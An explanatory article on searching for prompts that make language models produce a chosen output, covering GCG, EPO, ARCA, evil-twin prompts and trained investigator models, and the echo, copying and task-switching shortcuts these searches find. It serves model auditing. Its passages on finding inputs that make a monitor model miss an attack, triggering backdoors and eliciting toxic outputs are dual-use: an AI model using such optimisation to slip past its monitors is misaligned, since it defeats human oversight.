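# Echo, copying and task switching in prompts found by search for a target output

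## How a search finds a prompt for a given output

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, called the prompt, it computes which words are likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model whose passage is a conversation. Auditors, who examine these models for faults before or after release, mostly write a prompt, read the output, and then write another prompt. They can also work backwards, choosing an output and having a program search for a prompt that produces it, in the hope that the prompt will show what causes the output.

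Many different prompts lead to any given output, though, and most of them don't help explain it. For example, a model asked to repeat a sentence will generally repeat it. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups searched backward from an output, hoping to find a hidden trigger or an ordinary question that the model answers badly, but found prompts roughly like this one instead.

### What auditors hope to find

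*Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) clearly states the purpose of such a search. An AI agent might behave well in one context (everything in its input at the time) but slip a security hole into the code it writes if the context were a little different. An auditor who has seen only the first context would like a method that finds the second before it turns up in real use. Irving, Bloom and Korbak find the problem frustratingly concrete. Some string makes the same model produce a bad result, and anyone can confirm a candidate by running the model and reading its output, but finding the string is hard. They expected a solution to need access to the model's internal computations, and reported that no approach worked yet.

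One use they had in mind was auditing a model that monitors another model's work. The auditor would search for an input on which the monitor fails to report an attack. Another was auditing training by debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question. If the models systematically avoid some counterargument that would change the winner, a search could find it.

A reader commenting on *Eliciting Bad Contexts* pointed out that, with enough optimisation over the input, one can get a given model to say almost anything, so the existence of a string that produces a bad output proves very little. This is probably the central difficulty. The person who replied agreed and asked for a definition that also limits the inputs, so that it tests whether the model would produce the bad output when nobody had crafted the text to cause it. *Eliciting Bad Contexts* had already acknowledged that such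 a definition was subtle, and nobody in the exchange supplied one.

Bloom pointed to the method in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) as promising. It was designed to find readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model. He then joined a team that tested it in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which sets 715 tasks. In each task, a program must edit text to change a model's behaviour or internal activity in a specified way. Some tasks use backdoored models, which are trained to behave abnormally when the input contains a particular trigger. In these tasks, the auditor knows the abnormal behaviour and wants to find the trigger.

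Graham and colleagues want the resulting text to be fluent because they assume that fluent text is more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect, more revealing of the mechanism behind the behaviour, and more likely to represent a whole class of similar inputs. The first assumption is easy to accept. The one about mechanism is much less obvious, since a prompt like "please repeat the following" is fluent but may reveal little about the mechanism.

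### From text to a score

Before a model can process text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words, out of a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a probability that this token comes next. In greedy completion, a program takes the most probable token, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on like this until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a set length. The same prompt then always gives the same output. (Many chatbots draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is why their answers vary.)

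Let y be the target string, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, that the search tries to make the model produce exactly. The search looks for the prompt x that maximises log p(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model produces y after x. It changes only the prompt's tokens, usually one at a time, and leaves the model unchanged. This is called discrete prompt search because a token is either there or not, with nothing in between.

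The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the part of the target that already stands. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

For example, the target might be "the bridge is closed", with each word a single token. If a prompt gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.009 and the target's log-probability is about −4.7. The highest possible log-probability is 0, which requires a probability of 1 for every token.

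A prompt can get a high score without producing the target output. For example, if one prompt gives each of the four words a probability of 0.4, ahead of every rival, greedy completion returns the target and the score is about −3.7. If a second prompt gives the first three words 0.95 each, but then gives "closed" 0.3 and "open" 0.6, its score is much better, about −1.4, but greedy completion returns "the bridge is open". So we still need to run the model on a high-scoring prompt to confirm that it produces the target.

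Thompson and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments with a single target token. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. A logit is the raw number the model computes for a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. When the score is positive, the target is the model's most likely next token.

### One step of the search

A search cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of twelve tokens. Even testing every prompt that differs from a given one by a single token would take about 600,000 runs of the model. Searches therefore usually use the model's gradient to shortlist candidates.

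A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes when its inputs change slightly. To use one here, the program represents each position in the prompt as a row of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at that position and a 0 for every other token. The score is a smooth function of these numbers, although only rows with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere correspond to real text. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token at every position. The program uses these gradients to estimate how each possible replacement would change the score, and keeps the k replacements with the best estimates for each position.

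The estimate is rough because it describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas replacing a token is a full change from 0 to 1. So the program samples replacements from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and computes the true score. The next round starts from the best prompt.

In a constructed example, the prompt is "Is the river high today?" and the target is "the bridge is closed". For the third position, the gradient might shortlist "bridge", "road" and a meaningless fragment. Exact scoring then shows that "bridge" raises the target's log-probability most, so the search inserts it. "Bridge" is one of the target's own words, but the search selected it only because it raised the log-probability.

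Thompson and colleagues call their version Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It keeps eight prompts. In each round it makes 32 changed copies of each prompt, replacing one token per copy with one of the 512 shortlisted for that position, and scores all 256 copies. Over 300 rounds it scores 76,800 prompts, which takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. An earlier method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is the special case that keeps one prompt and does not score fluency.

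A search that changes one token at a time can miss an important two-token word, because replacing either token alone may make the text worse without raising the score. EPO therefore restarts every 30 rounds from a single surviving prompt. Results still depend heavily on luck. In 60 runs on the same neuron of the same model, from different random starting texts, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so an auditor learns little from one run that finds nothing.

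### The fluency penalty

Without further conditions such a search tends to produce gibberish, because readable text is a tiny part of all possible token sequences and nothing in the score favours it. EPO adds a fluency penalty, a term that lowers the score when the model finds the prompt's own text improbable. With pᵢ for the probability of the prompt's i-th token given the tokens before it, n for the number of tokens in the prompt, and f(x) for whatever the auditor wants to raise, the quantity to maximise is:

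L(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) · (−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ)

For a target string, f(x) can be log p(y | x). The average of the terms −log pᵢ is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for text the model predicts well and high for gibberish. λ sets how much fluency counts. The right value is hard to know beforehand, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once and keeps the best prompt for each.

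The prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for the target token "dog" in Pythia-12B, an open language model, show this effect. The first column of figures below comes from their results, the second is the logarithm of the perplexity they report, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Prompt | Logit difference | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
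| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| "canine not running", then code symbols and fragments | 4.57 | 8.81 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.6 |

A small λ selects the near-gibberish, and a large λ selects the text that reads best but pushes least towards "dog". Twelve-token slices of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 (standard deviation 1.1), so the first prompt is typical by this measure and the third is far outside the normal range.

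ContextBench prints the formula differently. Graham and colleagues write it as a loss, a quantity to minimise, and so begin with −f(x), which is correct. But they then add (λ/n) times the sum of log pᵢ. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and improbable text makes them more negative, so minimising the printed formula would favour gibberish, and more strongly the larger λ is. With λ at 1, the first prompt in the table gets −5.48 and the third gets −13.38, so the third wins on both terms. Maximising it instead would drive f(x) down. The loss that matches the original has a minus sign in front of the penalty:

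loss = −f(x) − (λ/n) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

The error is probably only in the printed formula. The same passage states that a higher λ gives more fluent output, which is true of the corrected formula, and the EPO prompts were more fluent than GCG's.

### Tools in 2026

For years, each of these methods had its own research code. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) brings them together in one open-source framework, with 17 search methods, 16 loss functions and more than 40 ready-made combinations. Its general formulation covers most of what auditors do. The program places a searched text t between a fixed prefix and a fixed suffix, either of which may be empty, and looks for the t that minimises the total loss over one or more such inputs. Extra conditions can go in the set of permitted texts, which could exclude certain words, or in the loss, which can include a fluency term. Ben-Tov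 and Sharif list safety audits and tests of what a model has memorised among the uses.

Some methods in the framework use gradients to rank replacement tokens, as EPO does. Others search among continuous vectors and convert the result back into tokens, and a third group uses no gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods on four open models, with equal limits on computation, by how well each raised the probability of a fixed opening for the model's reply. A method that replaces the gradient with random numbers had an average rank of about 5, against about 4.5 for GCG. This difference was not significant, because the threshold was a gap of 1.48. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from scoring many candidates exactly and keeping the best, regardless of how they were proposed.

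The framework does not cover language models trained to write such prompts. It also assumes the target output is given, although some audits search for the prompt and output together.

### Prompts that reach the target by another route

Suppose the logs of a city's travel assistant show that a user asked "Is the bridge open today?" and the assistant answered "the bridge is closed" on a day when the bridge was open. The rest of the conversation is lost. An auditor keeps the question and answer fixed and has a program search for the text that came before the question. The auditor wants to find the intended cause, which is the feature of the input that actually led to the fault. In other audits, the intended cause is a planted trigger.

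A shortcut is a prompt that scores well without containing the intended cause. All the prompts in this table are examples written by hand to show the differences.

| Kind | Text in front of the question | Why the target follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intended cause | "I'm coming from the north side by bicycle." | The assistant confuses a closed cycle path with a closed bridge. |
| Echo | "Repeat exactly: the bridge is closed." | The text contains the target and an instruction to repeat it. |
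| Copying | "the bridge is closed the bridge is closed" | The model continues the repetition. |
| Task switching, by translation | "Translate into English: le pont est fermé." | The target is the correct translation. |
| Task switching, by quotation | "The sign reads: danger, the bridge is closed, use the ferry. Quote the words between the commas." | The target is the correct quotation. |
| Question switching | "Police put barriers across the bridge last night. Why is everyone turning back?" | The target is an ordinary answer to the new question. |

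In an echo, the prompt contains the target string and tells the model to repeat it. In copying, the prompt contains words from the target and the model reproduces them without being told to. Language models have a strong tendency to copy, and training readily exploits it. Thompson and colleagues encountered this immediately. Unless they rejected every prompt containing the letters "dog", the search for "dog" often produced a prompt that just repeated the word several times.

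In task switching, the prompt gives the model another job, such as translating or quoting, whose correct result is the target. Question switching still has the model answer a question, but a different one. Graham and colleagues use both names and treat such results as specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally stated while missing its purpose. They add that a shortcut can be worth knowing about in its own right because it shows how the model responds.

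The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The quotation request in the table is close to an echo because the prompt contains the target, but the model has to pick out the passage from a description. If the target were a famous line of poetry, the request could name the poem without including any of the target's words. Question switching is harder to separate from the intended cause, since both put ordinary-looking information before the question. Here, the barriers make "the bridge is closed" a reasonable answer, while the bicycle leaves it false. The auditor has to know something about the bridge to see that, and log p(y | x) does not provide that knowledge.

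The fluency penalty doesn't help much with these examples either, because most of them are plain English. It may even favor the copied phrase, since repetition is highly predictable, which is why Graham and colleagues set a lower limit on cross-entropy as well as an upper one. A ban on the target's words would remove the echo, the copy and the quotation, but it would not remove the French sentence. Similarly, in the search for "dog", the prompts that the ban allowed contain "canine" and "animaux", the French for "animals".

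## Reversing GPT-2 under a ban on shared tokens

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tested a ban on prompts that shared tokens with the target output, using about a thousand targets. Their search program, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), audited two open models, GPT-2 (the version with 762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models continue text and were not trained to follow instructions. Telling them to repeat something is therefore less effective than telling a chatbot, but they readily copy text.

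The aim was to find rare failures before anyone deploys a model, such as a harmless prompt that the model completes with an insult.

### Changing the prompt and the output together

An auditor may be looking for an exact output or only a kind of output. Jones and colleagues cover both cases with an auditing objective φ(x, o), a function that scores how well a prompt x and its output o match the behaviour the auditor wants to find. For a fixed target, φ is 1 if o is the target and 0 otherwise. For a French prompt with an English output, φ adds a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is.

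With f(x) for the model's greedy completion of x, the problem is:

maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

Without the condition, the search could pair any French prompt with any English output, whether or not the model would ever produce one from the other. But the condition either holds or fails, so it gives the search no hint about which change would bring it closer. Jones and colleagues therefore replace it with a term that changes gradually:

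maximise φ(x, o) + w · log p(o | x)

The weight w sets how much the second term counts. When the output is fixed, φ is constant, so only the log-probability of the target affects the search.

If p(o | x) is above 0.5, the original condition must hold. A product of probabilities can exceed 0.5 only if every factor does, so each output token must be more probable than any alternative. In the earlier example where "open" displaced "closed", the whole target had a probability of about 0.26. In practice, the condition often held at probabilities much lower than 0.5, and the program checks it before stopping.

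ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or in the output, and keeps the others fixed. Because it can change both, it can put an insulting word into the output first and then search for harmless prompt tokens that make the word likely. Searching over the prompt alone would be possible, since the prompt determines the greedy output, but it would steer the output only indirectly.

Earlier methods that rely on gradients are bad at this. The gradient for an output token reflects how the token affects the probability of later tokens, but not the token's own probability given the preceding text. Nothing follows the last token, so its gradient from log p(o | x) is zero. ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, since one run of the model gives the probability of every vocabulary token at that position, and uses gradients only to estimate the rest.

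It also averages 32 gradients, each computed with a different random token in the position, instead of only taking the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues suspect this better estimates the effect of distant replacements. The program then scores the best 32 candidates exactly, and goes through all the positions up to 50 times.

### Reversing the two models

Reversing a model means finding a prompt that produces a given output. Jones and colleagues took their targets from CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles, and kept short comments that at least half the raters had called toxic. This gave 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. They tried prompts of two to eight tokens and ran each search five times from different random starts.

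"Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization" compares ARCA with two older methods, AutoPrompt and GBDA. Like ARCA, AutoPrompt replaces one token at a time, but it uses a single gradient, taken at the current token. GBDA adjusts a probability for every possible token at every position, then selects the most probable token for each position at the end.

On three-token targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these targets may have no prompt that produces them, so Jones and colleagues also report a normalised rate, which counts only the targets for which at least one run of any method succeeded. Leaving out the hardest targets makes all three methods look better.

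In a second experiment, the targets were the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022.

| Targets | Model | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token comments, normalised | GPT-2 | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators, any prompt tokens | GPT-2 | 72% | 58% | at most 5% |
| Senators, lowercase prompts only | GPT-2 | 55% | 30% | at most 5% |
| Senators, any prompt tokens | GPT-J | 58% | 50% | at most 5% |
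| Senators, lowercase prompts only | GPT-J | 41% | 26% | at most 5% |

These rates measure how good the search is, not how often it finds something wrong with the model. GPT-2 completes "guinea" with "pig", "winners and" with "losers", and "imposed the" with "death penalty". All three completions are ordinary English, but each counts as a success because raters had called the second half toxic when it stood alone as a comment.

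The results for senators are more informative. GPT-2 completes "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who no longer held that office. Someone could easily type either prompt, so an auditor would want to know about these faults.

"Iowa senator RPG" is harder to judge. It produces "Chris Murphy", who isn't from Iowa, and Jones and colleagues list this as a factual error. But the model may make this error only because of the stray "RPG", and an auditor would have to run "Iowa senator" alone to find out. Other prompts are just good descriptions of their outputs. For example, "Signing retired astronaut" leads to "Mark Kelly", who is a retired astronaut.

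Jones and colleagues also gave GPT-3, a larger model, 100 of the three-token prompts for toxic two-token comments. It produced the same comment for 4 of them and the same first token for 50. They judged 21 of the outputs toxic. These results suggest that the prompts' effects aren't entirely specific to GPT-2.

### What the ban blocks and what it lets through

In the reversal experiments, Jones and colleagues prohibited the prompt and output from sharing any token, to prevent what they call degenerate solutions, such as copying and repetition.

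Taken literally, the rule would be very easy to get around. GPT-2's vocabulary has different tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, and for a word with and without a space in front. The program therefore enforces something stricter. It puts each prompt token of more than three characters into lower case and removes its spaces. It then rejects the token if it starts with all but the last letter of some output token, or if it is itself the beginning of an output token. A token of fewer than three characters only has to be absent from the output as written. (As printed, the rule does not mention tokens of exactly three characters, which is probably a slip.)

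The table applies this rule to constructed prompts for the target "the bridge is closed", with each word of the target a single token.

| Text in the prompt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "the bridge is closed" | Blocked | "bridge" and "closed" are in the target. |
| "Bridges" | Blocked | In lower case it starts with "bridg". |
| "into" | Blocked | "is" without its last letter is "i", and "into" starts with "i". |
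| "closing" | Allowed | It starts with "closi" and not with "close". |
| "CLOSED", if the tokeniser cuts it into "CL" and "OSED" | Allowed | "CL" is not in the target as written, and "osed" is the end of "closed", not its beginning. |
| "shut to all traffic" | Allowed | The words mean the same but share no letters that the rule compares. |
| "Translate to English: le pont est fermé" | Allowed | The target is the correct translation. |

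As expected, the rule allows synonyms and translations, but it also blocks harmless words. In the last row, "Translate into English" would fail only because it shares "into" with the target.

If the target output contains the word "a", the rule as printed would reject every prompt token of more than three characters, because removing the last letter of "a" leaves an empty string, and every word starts with the empty string. The published prompts fit this reading. The search returned "fox TVFBI bc" for "hes a criminal" and "Hey @CNN666" for "you are a disgrace". Some of the gibberish may therefore come from the ban.

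Jones and colleagues found that their rule matched an intuitive idea of no overlap, but it still allowed some copies. The prompt "Kward and" led to "awkward", "HUSH NY tv" to "hush", and "externalToA naïve naïve" to "naïve". The first prompt contains the end of the target word, which the rule doesn't check. In the other two, the tokeniser probably cut the same letters into different or very short pieces.

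They don't report what the search returned without the ban, so we can't tell how many copies it prevented. Thompson and colleagues' experience with "dog" suggests it prevented many. Graham and colleagues later used a related ban in tasks where a program edits a story.

### Lowercase prompts and scores for single words

The ban did not remove every useless prompt in the search for senators, and many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words. A model that has just seen several names in a row is likely to continue with another name, even one that shares no tokens with the list. This is close to task switching, because the prompt turns the task into continuing a list.

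Jones and colleagues therefore ran the search again with only lowercase tokens, and ARCA's success rate on GPT-2 fell from 72% to 55%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the loss of useless lists, because the restriction also excludes all prompts with place names in their usual spelling, such as "Florida governor".

Jones and colleagues also changed the auditing objective. In the search for harmless prompts with toxic outputs, the auditor doesn't fix the output, so the program needs a measure of toxicity. With a neural classifier, a trained model that rates a whole text, the optimiser found texts that scored well but did not show the behaviour that Jones and colleagues wanted. They replaced the classifier with a unigram score, which rates each token alone and adds up the logarithms of the ratings. A result counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01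 and at least one output token had one above 0.5.

This repair let ARCA find many prompts that actually lead from harmless words to insults, while AutoPrompt found none. However, scoring words one at a time ignores their context. For example, Jones and colleagues list "black hole" as a toxic output for the prompt "Did you hear that quantum predicted miniature", presumably because one of the two words had a high score by itself.

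The same weakness is easier to see in their search for French or German prompts that lead to English. The score adds up how French, German or English each token is. One French prompt is "chef chef", which GPT-2 continues with "at the restaurant". Many others consist of "tenant", "lieu", "latitude", "conduit" and "affluent". All of these words are both French and English, so the text can be English throughout, with no change of language. In other cases the French or German word is the beginning of an English one. The French "trop" leads to "ical cycl", the start of "tropical cyclone", and the German "hast" leads to "ened to", which makes "hastened to".

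Most of the examples above are specification gaming, because they score well without changing the language. A few may be abrupt changes of language, which is how Jones and colleagues present these results. Plain repetition also came back here, as when the prompt "Bei von Bei von" produced "Bei von Bei von". Jones and colleagues state their ban on shared tokens only for the reversal experiments, so it may not have applied to this prompt.

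### Readable remains in garbled prompts

An auditor might still find a few words in a gibberish prompt that point to the cause of the output. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) give some evidence for this in *Prompts have evil twins*. They started with an ordinary prompt, drew 100 outputs from the model, and searched for another prompt that made those outputs as likely as possible. They call the result an evil twin because it works much like the original but is garbled.

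One original was "Name two ways to aerate soil." Its twin was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Melamed and colleagues measure how closely a prompt matches the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities of possible outputs under the two prompts, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical. The twin scored 3.7. GPT-4, which had seen the same 100 outputs, guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This guess was readable but functionally much further from the original, with a score of 19.4.

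The twin also contains a good part of the original. Some of it may be left over from GPT-4's guess, which already contained "aerate soil" and was the starting point for the most successful searches. But the search must have added "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two", because the guess contains neither "two" nor "ways". A ban on shared tokens would not have excluded "két", because it is in another language.

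This is encouraging, but 100 different outputs narrow down the prompt far more than one does. A prompt that tells the model to repeat one particular output makes the other 99 less likely. An auditor with a single target doesn't have the other outputs to help rule out such a prompt.

### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied garbled prompts for single targets. They cut Wikipedia passages off before the end of a sentence and had the open model Pythia-6.9B continue them. They removed cases where the model's continuation resembled the real one, since the model might have memorised the passage. For each remaining continuation, they used a variant of GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that produced it exactly. This gave 208 prompts, whose continuations averaged 8.4 tokens. The search did not ban shared tokens, but a ten-token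 prompt has little room to repeat a continuation of about eight tokens.

Their first test used a program that removed one token at a time, kept the shorter prompt whenever the output stayed exactly the same, and stopped when no further deletion was possible. It shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic pieces made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. Part of the gibberish is therefore padding, added because the search has to fill ten token positions.

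The last token could almost never be deleted. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked up how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the model's training text. Most pairs inside the garbled prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. One prompt ends with "Railroad serves" and a character that cannot be displayed, and the output is "the city of Terre Haute, Indiana." Such an ending explains why the output starts as it does, but does little to explain why it names this city.

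In a second test, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training text. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the output unchanged. The average token had 303 such substitutes, but the median was 15, so a few tokens have very many. The researchers call these tokens fillers. The tokens with few substitutes are keywords, and their substitutes tend to be related to them in meaning. For example, "Irish" can stand in for "Ireland", and "Iran" for "Tehran".

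Changing a keyword sometimes changes the output in a way that makes sense. With "Phoenix" in one prompt, the output ended by calling a place the largest city in Arizona. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the ending to "the largest city in Canada". The effect is weak overall. About 3% of all replacements changed exactly one word of the output, and in 59% of those cases the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one.

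The four researchers labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant while looking at both the prompt and the output. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 substitutes. For unimportant tokens, their text gives a median of 15 but their full table gives 35. The higher figure is more likely, because 15 is the median for all tokens together. Either way, their judgement was a useful guide to the keywords, but it was not very consistent. On a sample of 50 tokens that all four labelled, they all agreed on 63.3%.

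An auditor also sees the output, so this part of the test is realistic. But a token can matter to the found prompt without being part of the intended cause. In one case, the original passage ended with "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark. The model continued, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The found prompt contains "critics" and ends with a quotation mark, and neither could be deleted. An auditor could correctly infer from this prompt that someone is quoting a review, but anyone could guess that from the output, and the prompt contains no clue to the critic or the magazine.

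The order of the tokens matters too, so the keywords are more than a list of topics. When the researchers shuffled all the tokens, the overlap between the new and old output fell to 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. When they kept the last token in place and shuffled the rest, the overlap was still only 0.06.

Most of these patterns also appear in ordinary text. The same deletion program could shorten more than 99.5% of the original Wikipedia prompts, and it removed 61% of their tokens on average, so a deletable token is not a sign that a machine wrote the prompt. In five further models, the share of garbled prompts that could lose a token ranged from 86% for Pythia-12B to 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct. OLMo-7B-Instruct is the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions, and its prompts lost 0.4 tokens on average. Deletion may remove much less from prompts for instruction-trained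 models, which are the kind auditors mostly examine.

### Influence and its limits

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) applied the evil-twin method to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens, so that its garbled prompts would consist of real words. They removed each token in turn and measured the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it, which they call the token's influence.

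One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In models without instruction training, this top token was most often punctuation, while nouns were the most common type at lower ranks. The garbled prompts also used words rare in the training text, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally frequent, the garbled prompts for the story model scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the original prompts.

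An example from the story model shows that a familiar word can be misleading. The original sentence was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The garbled version has nineteen words, beginning with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", with "Tom" in the middle and "dancers" and a full stop at the end. In the original, "Tom" has an influence of 7.65, second only to the full stop. In the garbled version, the three most influential tokens are the full stop (16.23), "Bee" (2.75) and "dancers" (0.74). A reader who knew the original would probably mistake "Tom" for the clue in the garbled version.

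Removing one token at a time can also understate a token's influence. If two tokens have the same effect, removing either one changes little, so both get a low score even though removing both would change the output. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a token is irrelevant.

Melamed and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at the last token. These distinguished garbled prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, even when they used only a few features. So a garbled prompt can produce nearly the same output as the original while the model is in a recognisably different state. It isn't clear how much this difference matters. When the researchers switched off the features that best separated the two groups, performance did not generally drop more for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a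 keyword works by the same mechanism in the garbled prompt as in the text that originally caused the output.

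## An investigator model that learned to say "repeat after me"

Searches that build a prompt one token at a time often return gibberish, but language models write readable text by default. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, which they call an investigator model, to read a target string and write a prompt meant to elicit it.

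The investigator and discrete prompt search use the same score, the log-probability of the target. But a method like GCG starts from scratch for each target, while the investigator trains on many thousands of targets and can then write a prompt for a new one straight away. To do this, it has to learn a general way of turning a target into a prompt, and copying the target into the prompt is about the simplest.

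Li and colleagues also used investigators for behaviours described in words, but their experiment on ordinary web text shows the problem most clearly.

### Training on reversed pairs

The model under investigation was the version of Llama-3.1 8B that only continues text. It is an open model with 8 billion parameters. The investigator started as a copy of this model.

In the first stage, supervised training, Li and colleagues took a million 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and had the target model continue each one greedily. They then trained the investigator to write the original passage when given its continuation. This avoids the hard step of searching for a prompt that produces a given output, because running the target model on any passage gives a correct pair.

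After this stage, the investigator wrote prompts on the right subject. For a target about teaching strategies, it tended to write something about education. But these prompts usually didn't make the exact target very likely.

The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts with one marked as better. The investigator wrote five candidate prompts for each of 25,000 other targets. In each pair of candidates, the winner x_w was the prompt that made the target more probable, and the loser x_l was the other. With p_θ for the investigator during training and p_ref for the investigator as it was before, the loss to minimise is:

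loss = −log σ( β · [ log (p_θ(x_w | y) / p_ref(x_w | y)) − log (p_θ(x_l | y) / p_ref(x_l | y)) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the investigator becomes more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser than it was at the start. A larger β keeps the investigator closer to its starting point. This stage doesn't use the original passages, so it doesn't reward prompts for resembling the text that actually led to the target.

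Some of these DPO runs produced an investigator that mostly repeated the target. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", it wrote "repeat after me, most inexhaustible source of magic". This could start when one of five candidates happens to contain half of the target. That candidate will probably win all its comparisons, and the investigator will then write more prompts like it.

The size of β matters because DPO approximately maximises the average log-probability of the target minus β times the KL divergence from the starting investigator. Suppose the starting investigator's varied prompts give a target an average log-probability of −75, while one copying prompt gives it −10. Suppose also that the starting investigator gives this copying prompt a log-probability of −70. An investigator that always writes the copying prompt then has a KL divergence of 70.

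| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing varied prompts | −75 | −75 |
| Always write the copying prompt | −10 − 70 = −80 | −10 − 7 = −17 |

With β at 1, copying isn't quite worth the change. With β at 0.1, which is the value Li and colleagues give, it is much the better choice. (Their printed algorithm passes 0.5 to DPO instead, but copying would win at that value too, with −45.)

In the abstract of the conference version, Li and colleagues describe the aim as emulating the posterior distribution over prompts, which means writing each prompt as often as it would have come before the target if the target model had written both. In their theory, the investigator does this when the weights on variety and fluency are both 1. Text rarely repeats a whole passage immediately, so such an investigator would rarely write a copy. Lower weights allow a higher score but remove this protection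 against copying.

### Penalising the prompts of earlier rounds

Li and colleagues wanted several ways of reaching each target, so they added further rounds of training. They adapted an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, which builds up a mixture by adding one new component at a time. Here each component is an investigator. The reward for a prompt in round i is:

r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − λ · log p̄(x | y)

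The first term is the usual log-probability of the target. In the second, p̄(x | y) is the probability of generating this prompt for this target, averaged over the investigators from all earlier rounds. The weight λ was 0.5, which is the weight on variety (0.6) minus the weight on fluency (0.1).

A log-probability is never positive, so subtracting it adds to the reward. The less likely the earlier investigators were to write a prompt, the more its reward rises. For example, suppose a copying prompt gives the target a log-probability of −10 and has a log-probability of −6 under the earlier investigators. Its reward is −10 + 3 = −7. A prompt that lists facts might give the target a log-probability of only −70 but have a log-probability of −150 under the earlier investigators, so its reward is −70 + 75 = 5. The second prompt gets the higher reward, although it makes the target far less likely.

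The first round has no earlier investigators, so the formula assigns every prompt the same probability. This makes the second term constant, and the round is ordinary DPO. Each later round starts again from the supervised investigator.

The penalty on copying barely weakens in later rounds. By round four, the copying investigator makes up only a third of the average, but this lowers log p̄ for its prompts by at most log 3, or about 1.1. The reward therefore changes by at most about 0.55, which is small compared with whole-prompt log-probabilities in the tens or hundreds.

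Rewording the instruction to repeat doesn't easily avoid the penalty either. "Say this back to me" may be a new opening, but the earlier investigator would readily predict the rest of the target after its first few words. A paraphrase of the target would have a better chance, because the penalty measures how probable the prompt's wording is, not which strategy it uses.

The same term also favours gibberish, which earlier investigators would almost never write. The fluency weight of 0.1 is probably too low to prevent this by itself, but DPO only compares prompts that an investigator has written, and the supervised investigator writes mostly normal text. When Li and colleagues ran nine rounds, fluency and the target's log-probability both fell in the second round and then recovered, while variety rose and then slowly declined. They saw little gain after about four rounds.

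### Results on 4,096 targets

For the test, Li and colleagues made 4,096 more pairs of web passages and continuations. Their stated goal was to find a prompt that scored at least as well as the original passage, whether or not the two were similar.

They report the average score of the prompts, the best score among each target's prompts (probably 25) averaged over targets, and the entropy, which measures how varied the prompts for one target are.

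| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
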